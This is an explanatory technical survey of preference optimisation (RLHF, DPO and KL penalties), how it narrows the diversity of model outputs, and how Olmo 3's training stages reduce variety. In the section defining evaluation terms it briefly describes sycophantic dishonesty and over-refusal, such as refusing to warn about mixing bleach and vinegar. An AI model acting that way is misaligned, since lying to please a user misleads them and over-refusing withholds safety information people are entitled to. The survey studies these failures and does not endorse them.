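# Trade-offs of preference optimisation: diversity, honesty and refusal, and how to evaluate them together

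## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then aims to make answers like the better one more probable and answers like the other less probable. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method from 2023. Both make a model's answers more useful on average, but they can also narrow the range of its answers, lead it to favour agreement and confidence over truth, and make it refuse too much or too little. The mathematics of the training objective partly explains these effects.

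### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make a very large body of text as probable as possible, which produces a base model. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that this objective puts statistical likelihood ahead of factual correctness, and that a base model learns to continue a document, which is a different task from doing what a user wants.

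An example from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly continues with George W. Bush. It then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. The model can produce the right answer but has not been trained to stop there. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder case, in which half of all people believe a misconception. A good assistant should be able to recognise the misconception, but should not state it as true in half of its answers about it.

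The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers, known as demonstrations, and continue the next-token training on those answers. This teaches the model the form of an assistant's reply. SFT is limited because somebody has to write the good answers, and the training does not reward an equally good answer in different words.

Comparisons avoid this problem. In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates two answers to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 points but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer. The rater also doesn't need to be able to write the ideal answer. A widely used public dataset from the AI company Anthropic contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses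 and a label showing which one a human preferred.

The choice of answer pairs limits what a model can learn from the labels. Zhao warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse habits of format or refusal and nothing about subtle factual errors. Pairs also contain unintended patterns. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this for a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data and intermediate versions. In the unfiltered data, the chosen answer tended to be much longer than the rejected one. The difference was at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones, so for ordinary chat the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

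### From comparisons to a reward

To train on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them to a number. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a given prompt has a reward r(y), and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

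Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that y⁺ is preferred. A reward gap of 1 in its favour raises this to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), averaged over all the pairs, which pushes the reward of each preferred answer y⁺ above that of the rejected answer y⁻.

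This formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change any predicted comparison, so a reward of 5 does not mean that an answer is good in absolute terms, and a reward model can rank one false answer above another. Zhao adds that the reward represents whatever the raters were responding to. That includes their instructions, expertise, tiredness and disagreements about values.

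### The objective and its optimum

In the second half of RLHF the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Left to itself, this process would drift towards any text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started:

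maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

In this formula, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. E is the average over answers drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it is supposed to preserve variety by stopping the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

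The objective has an exact solution:

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The constant Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π∗(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this is substituted into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel, leaving β log Z − β KL(π‖π∗). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the optimum.

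The best model under this objective is a reweighted version of the reference model. It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability, however high its reward.

A small example shows what β does. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to clean a sink with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which releases chlorine gas. The reference model has only two answers: a bare "No.", with probability 0.8, and a "No" that explains the danger, with probability 0.2. The reward model gives the bare answer 1 and the explained answer 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.8 × e¹ ≈ 2.17 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. At β = 0.25 the exponents, which are the rewards divided by β, become 4 and 8, and the probabilities become 0.07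 and 0.93.

| | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare "No." (reward 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| "No", with the reason (reward 2) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Average reward | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.11 | 1.27 |

The raters' preferences are the same in both trained columns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means they would pick the explained answer 73% of the time. With the weaker penalty, the language model gives that answer 93% of the time, and as β shrinks further, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

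### Direct preference optimisation

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO avoids the problem. The expression for the reward above contains β log Z, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt. When one reward is subtracted from the other, as Bradley–Terry requires, Z cancels:

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β log(π∗(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π∗(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)).

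The table offers a check. At β = 1 the right-hand side is log(0.40/0.20) − log(0.60/0.80), which comes to 1 apart from rounding, the gap between the two rewards. The probabilities of a trained model thus contain a reward model already. Rafailov and colleagues replaced π∗ with the model in training, π, and fitted it to the comparisons in the way one would fit a reward model:

DPO loss = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)))].

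This time E is the average over the pairs in the dataset. The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward of an answer, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. At the start π equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each update then pushes towards a higher probability for the preferred answer and a lower one for the rejected answer, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

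DPO is practical because it needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training, only a fixed set of preference pairs. The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In theory the methods share the same optimum, but with finite data and real training runs they can reach different solutions.

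### What "better" can mean

According to Zhao, a deployed assistant should answer helpfully, avoid misleading claims, refuse harmful requests and calibrate its uncertainty. A preference comparison combines all four properties into a single judgement, so we have to assess each one separately to see how training has changed it. The question about bleach and vinegar can serve as an example.

| Answer | What the model internally represents as true | Verdict |
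|---|---|---|
| "No. They give off chlorine gas, so use one or the other." | The mixture is dangerous | Truthful, honest, helpful |
| "No." | The mixture is dangerous | Truthful and honest, less helpful |
| "Yes, that works well." | The mixture is safe | Untruthful but honest |
| "Yes, that works well." | The mixture is dangerous | Untruthful and dishonest |
| "I don't know." | Nothing definite | Honest abstention |
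| "I can't discuss dangerous chemicals." | The mixture is dangerous | Over-refusal |

A model is truthful when what it says matches the facts, and honest when what it says matches what it internally represents as true. The two "Yes" answers in the table are identical, so only evidence about the model's internal state could distinguish the mistake from the lie. A common cause of such lies is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's belief even when it is wrong. In this example, the user might have written that they mix the two every week and it has always been fine.

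Abstention and refusal both leave the user without an answer, but a model abstains because it lacks the knowledge and refuses because it treats an answer as unsafe. A model should refuse a user who asks how to gas a neighbour with the same two products, even though full instructions could be truthful, honest and, from that user's point of view, helpful. Refusing a harmless request that merely resembles a harmful one is over-refusal. In the sink example, over-refusal withholds a safety warning.

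A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, which can only be measured over many answers. Suppose the model says it is 70% sure the mixture is dangerous. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of all the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong, provided it reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Helpfulness is the most loosely defined of these terms. It means how well an answer serves what the user is trying to do, but in practice it often means what raters or judge models prefer.

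### Preference training in 2026

Preference optimisation used to make up most of a model's training after pretraining, but it is now one of several stages. Lambert divides current practice into SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last resembles the second half of RLHF, but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

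Some developers skip preference training when every answer can be checked. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes straight from SFT to verifiable rewards because noise from a learned reward model could overwhelm the training signal. A practitioners' guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work, and says the method shapes taste well but correctness poorly. Developers still use preferences for open-ended questions, which no program can check. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. The developers put that stage last because such a reward is easy to exploit, and starting late limits how long the model trains against it. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own current answers. The order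 of stages also varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2 as running SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, has reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end.

Olmo 3 describes in detail how these stages are combined. Its Instruct version, intended for ordinary chat, went through SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, DPO on about 260,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on about 172,000 prompts. In the last stage, the model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Programs score the answers for mathematics, code and instructions with checkable constraints. For general chat, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1, so a model's judgement of quality still affects training at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues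 also dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and reported no resulting instability. In the DPO stage, they divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer and set β to 5. For a 500-token answer, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.01 on the ordinary log-ratio, so their β cannot be compared with values from the standard loss.

Many of the "preferences" in this recipe involve no rater. The team took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. They tested this on Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering. Further SFT on the large model's answers alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9, so the useful information was in the contrast between the two answers. In a separate comparison,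 based on one run of each variant, SFT alone scored 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7, SFT with reinforcement learning 71.9, and all three together 74.1.

The individual scores behind averages like these can move in opposite directions. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, from 42.2 to 69.7. The final reinforcement learning stage then lowered it to 59.8. On the team's safety tests, DPO lowered the score from 92.1 to 88.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.5. Mathematics scores improved at both stages.

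## Why preference training concentrates probability on a few answers

In mode collapse, a model puts nearly all of its probability on one or a few kinds of answer. Researchers have two main explanations for why preference training can cause this. The first is that, at the optimum of the training objective, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. The second is that the training data favours familiar text, because raters tend to prefer it even when it is no better than the alternative. Models also collapse on some tasks where neither explanation predicts it, and the cause there seems to be how training proceeds from step to step.

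### The odds between two answers

The equation behind DPO relates the reward gap between two answers to their probabilities in the optimal model, π∗. Dividing it by β and rearranging gives, for any two answers y₁ and y₂,

log(π∗(y₁)/π∗(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out what a model would do if training optimised its objective perfectly. The first term on the right is the log-odds of y₁ over y₂ in the reference model, and the second is the reward gap divided by β. In the bleach and vinegar example, the explained answer starts with log-odds of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. At β = 0.25, the reward gap adds 4, which brings the odds to about 14 to 1 in favour of the explained answer.

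If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other are e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. This makes the better answer e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other, although under the Bradley–Terry model raters would pick it only 52.5% of the time. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

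When two answers have equal rewards, the reward term cancels and the optimal model gives them in the same proportion as the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is common with verifiable rewards, since every correct answer usually scores 1 and every wrong one 0. If the reference model produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal model. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct ones. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to be likely, though the objective preserves the reference model's imbalance rather than creating it.

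If the rarer answer has the higher reward, exactly one value of β makes the two equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 in the reference model, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts their balance point at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the more familiar output was more likely at β = 0.15 and the better-rewarded one at β = 0.10. For the two answers about bleach, the balance point is 1/1.39, or 0.72. When dozens of good answers differ in both reward and familiarity, a single β usually cannot balance them all.

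### From a majority to near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the same mathematics to raters who disagree. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. The odds are 4 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of log 4, about 1.39. Training divides this gap by β, so at β = 0.1 it becomes 10 log 4. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal model favours the majority's answer by 4^10, or 1,048,576, to 1 and gives it 99.9999% of the time.

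In general, preference training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100.

| Raters who prefer the answer | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The figures assume equal reference probabilities. At β = 0.1 and a split of 80 to 20, the reference model would have to give the minority's answer about a million times as often as the majority's for the trained model to give both equally often. With equal reference probabilities, the model reproduces the raters' own split only at β = 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this goal "preference matching" and recommends it only for prompts with no single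 correct answer.

Amplifying the majority preference can be useful. If one rater in five wrongly prefers an answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar, a model that ignores that minority is safer than one that represents it. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the public Anthropic dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. In that case, a low β works like a majority vote and removes the noise.

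Concentrating probability is harmful when the variation in answers is meaningful. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey question on how to reduce income inequality, with support of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% for four policies. At β = 0.1, the same rule gives the leading policy more than 99.99% of the probability. Concentration can also hurt problem-solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, the model at β = 0.1 would try coordinates in fewer than 2% of its attempts, a serious handicap on a problem that only coordinates can solve.

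Preference training can also narrow a model's style. Slocum and colleagues argue that a model would settle on one of two synonyms even if raters only slightly preferred it. If raters had no preference at all, the model would keep the reference model's proportions, but the top row of the table shows that a very small preference is enough to shift them.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the problem starts earlier, with the comparisons themselves. They cite psychological research showing that people like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Raters may therefore favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and write the reward as

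r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true(y) is the real quality of the answer and α is the weight of the bias. The reference model's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the optimal model gives

π∗(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

If α is positive, the exponent on π_ref is greater than 1, so among answers of equal quality, common ones gain probability at the expense of rare ones.

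To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. As a measure of typicality, they computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A Bradley–Terry regression showed that the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In a regression on all 28,283 pairs that controlled for correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

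This is good evidence that typicality predicts helpfulness ratings, but the pairs match only on correctness. A clear and well-organised answer may be both more probable under a language model and more helpful, so α may partly measure real quality. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That evidence is weaker because they did not control for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the labels in one dataset.

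Suppose, for example, that a user asks for a joke about cars, and the reference model has two equally funny ones. It tells the old joke 75% of the time and the fresh one 25%, so the odds are 3 to 1. Without typicality bias, preference training leaves the odds at 3 to 1 for every β. With the bias, if α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 9 to 1. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the odds become 729 to 1.

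The fitted value of 0.57 can't be inserted directly here, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both jokes are 20 tokens long, the matching coefficient is 0.57/20, or about 0.03. At β = 0.1, this gives an exponent of 1.29 and odds of about 4 to 1, whereas inserting 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7 and odds of about 1,600 to 1. At β = 0.01, the correctly scaled odds would be about 70 to 1. If the jokes differ in length, the bias is no longer a simple power of π_ref. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality with base models, whereas the reference model in training is normally an SFT model with different probabilities. The experiment supports a positive α but doesn't determine the exponent for a particular model.

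Language models now do some of the labelling, so the bias could reinforce itself if training makes them prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They tested the model from each stage of training (base, SFT and DPO) as both a writer and a judge of short stories. The trained models wrote more predictable stories than the base models. Surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7 to 9% lower for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% lower for Zephyr.

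Preference training increased each model's estimated preference for the more predictable of two stories by less than one percentage point, if at all, when the model judged which was better. The upper bound on the increase was about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards predictable stories before preference training. The study used only ten story prompts, so it could have missed a small effect, but it found no sign of a strong feedback loop.

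Reward models can also contribute to the concentration of probability on a few answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can favour the writing style of its own base model. A language model that shares this style may then receive inflated rewards regardless of the quality of its answers, even if the human raters did not prefer familiar text.

### How much the KL penalty protects

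The optimal model gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them, and they rely on this property to argue that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse in their system. The mathematics is right, but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. With raters split 80 to 20 and β = 0.1, the minority's answer would appear about once in a million samples.

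The KL penalty can be very weak. If a model puts all its probability on a single answer y, its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/π_ref(y)). If the reference model gives that answer once in a thousand times, the divergence is 6.9, and at β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.069. The collapsed model then scores higher than the reference model if its answer's reward exceeds the reference model's average reward by more than 0.069. With a reward gap of that size, raters would prefer the higher-reward answer only about 52% of the time.

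Slocum and colleagues trace the difficulty to the KL penalty, which uses a single weight, β, for two different effects. The penalty rewards the model for spreading its probability widely and for giving answers that are likely under the reference model. They propose weighting the two effects separately.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) states the limit as a theorem about strategies, meaning groups of solutions that training tends to reinforce together. For any fixed KL penalty, the optimum puts almost all its probability on one strategy once the ratio of reward gap to β exceeds a finite threshold. If the best strategy starts with 10% of the probability, a ratio of 6.8 is enough to raise this to at least 99%, by the log-ratio formula for reverse KL. At β = 0.01, that is a reward gap of 0.068.

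The experiments used verifiable rewards rather than human preferences. Models were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Runs with a KL penalty still ended in a sudden loss of accuracy, as did runs with a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL.

The KL penalty can still be useful. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity fell continuously during training without it. Adding the penalty preserved some of the base model's variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks. This trade-off was worthwhile when the base model was already capable, but with a weak base model the penalty could interfere with learning.

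### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty used so far, KL(π‖π_ref), is called reverse KL and averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's answers, so it becomes large when the trained model gives very low probability to answers that the reference model often produces. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, which suggests that developers could preserve diversity by replacing reverse KL with forward KL.

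GX-Chen and colleagues explain why this need not follow. The textbook picture comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. Reverse KL then settles on one peak, while forward KL spreads across them. A language model is far more flexible and can come close to a target with many peaks under either measure, so what matters is the shape of the target. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimal model is

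π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep the proportions they had in the reference model.

When rewards are unequal, forward KL concentrates probability less than reverse KL does. In the bleach example at β = 0.25, the explained answer has a probability of 0.81 under forward KL and 0.93 under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, the bare "No." has a probability of 0.008 under forward KL and about 10^−43 under reverse KL. As β falls, the losing answer's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, and exponentially under reverse KL. Even under forward KL, though, the model gives the winning answer more than 99% of the time at β = 0.01. In the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues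 conclude that both penalties tend to favour a single high-reward region under common settings.

Experiments on language models have given conflicting results on whether forward or reverse KL is better. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that forward KL and JS penalties improved both the accuracy of single answers and the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. With reverse KL or no penalty, that chance declined. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for mathematics in a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A likely reason is that forward KL kept the model's answers too random.

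*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes a similar trade-off when a model is trained directly to match a target distribution. Forward KL preserves more of the original diversity but can leave probability on poor answers. Huang and colleagues' failed JS runs are another reason to doubt that changing the divergence is a general solution.

### When equally good answers still collapse

According to the log-ratio formula, equally rewarded answers should keep their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the optimal model approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out as β shrinks. If the only three correct answers have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, they end up with 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so a very small β produces no collapse among the correct answers in this case.

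In practice, training can make a model collapse onto one answer even when another earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

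Dymetman suggests that collapse can occur because a real model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, so training can only produce an imperfect approximation. In Dymetman's example, one candidate is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions among the correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher on the objective because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs its larger penalty.

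The path that training takes may matter as well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the objective with no penalty, which maximises only the average reward. In an idealised model that adjusts a score for each possible answer, the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

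The model learns from its own samples, so an answer it gives more often receives more reinforcement. The amount is the answer's current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and each earn a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has a probability of 0.2 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. The more common one receives reinforcement of 0.10 and the other only 0.06, so the gap between them widens although they are equally good.

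Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as inevitable, but under their equation it also slows down. As the wrong answer's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the advantage of each correct answer also falls to 0.02. If every possible answer had the same reward, the odds would not change. In an experiment on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded peaks, GRPO nevertheless put most of its probability on one peak, even with a bonus for randomness.

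Sinha and colleagues see the KL penalty as only opposing this pressure. With the penalty, the optimum restores the reference model's proportions among ties, but the pull towards those proportions is weak when β is small, and a run may end long before it takes effect. An answer that has vanished from the model's samples also receives no direct reinforcement. This would explain why the runs with 1 and 2 collapsed when the formula predicted they wouldn't, although that experiment did not separate this cause from the one Dymetman proposes.

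### How the explanations fit together

Typicality bias and majority amplification are compatible. Putting the biased reward into the log-ratio formula gives

log(π∗(y₁)/π∗(y₂)) = (1 + α/β) log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r_true(y₁) − r_true(y₂))/β.

The bias affects the optimised model only through the ratio α/β, so a strong penalty (large β) nearly removes its effect and a weak one magnifies it. In the HelpSteer data, a one-standard-deviation increase in typicality multiplied the odds that raters preferred an answer by at least 1.42. If a reward model learns that preference accurately, optimisation at β = 0.1, an ordinary value, raises this factor to the tenth power, or about 33. This is on top of any advantage the more typical answer already had in the reference model.

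The accounts differ on what happens when a rare answer is slightly better. The old joke starts with odds of 3 to 1 over the fresh one, so the fresh joke must be better by (α + β) log 3 to become equally likely. Without bias, this threshold shrinks towards zero as β falls, so strong enough optimisation makes the better joke more likely. With bias, the threshold stays above α log 3 however small β becomes, and a joke that is better by less than that always remains less likely. More comparisons would not help, since they would only measure the biased preference more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about a perfectly estimated reward. It also cautions that fine-tuning does not always lead to collapse, because some models give answers that are more varied than the target data.

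Typicality bias cannot explain the collapse onto 1 or 2, because a program, not human raters, gave the rewards. Yet most of those runs settled on the number the base model already preferred, just as they would have with biased raters. Repetition of a model's most familiar answer is therefore weak evidence of bias in the preference data. Direct tests of the comparisons, such as the one on HelpSteer, are more informative.

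## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training

Researchers measure how much variety a model has lost by sampling it many times on each prompt and comparing its answers with the base model's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did this for every stage of Olmo 3's training. The finished chat and reasoning models kept a little over a third of the base model's variety in meaning. More of the loss appeared at SFT than at preference training, but the split between stages varied with the training data and the task.

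### Measuring variety

Suppose a model gives these four answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time":

1. Time is a river that carries us along.
2. The years flow past like a stream.
3. We drift on the current of our days.
4. Time is a thief that empties our pockets.

The first three share one idea and the fourth has a different one. To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model that turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. In an idealised case, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they share an idea and 0 if they don't. Three of the six pairs then differ, so the score is 0.5. Four versions of the river would score 0, and four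 unrelated ideas would score 1.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers, one writes the similarities in a K × K table, divides every entry by K and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

In the idealised example, the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, which gives a Vendi score of 1.75. Four identical answers would score 1, and four unrelated answers would score 4.

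Real answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a style, so their embeddings are fairly similar even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical similarity of about 0.7 between such answers, measured with a common embedding model. The Vendi score is useful for comparing models, but it can be far below the number of distinct ideas. If 16 answers contained 16 different ideas, each with a similarity of 0.7 to all the others, their score would be only 3.9.

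Lexical variety depends only on the words used. Karouzos and colleagues count the distinct runs of one to five tokens in a set of answers and divide by the number expected by chance in that much text. The three river metaphors share hardly any words, so they would score well on this measure even though they all make the same comparison.

An embedding model may also place contradictory answers close together, such as "Mixing bleach and vinegar is safe" and "Mixing bleach and vinegar is dangerous", because they share a topic and most of their words. The fourth measure therefore uses a classifier that estimates whether one answer entails or contradicts another. The score is 0 when all the answers entail one another, about 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh entailments.

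### The stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and removed any reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only final answers. The Think and Instruct models each went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

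The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

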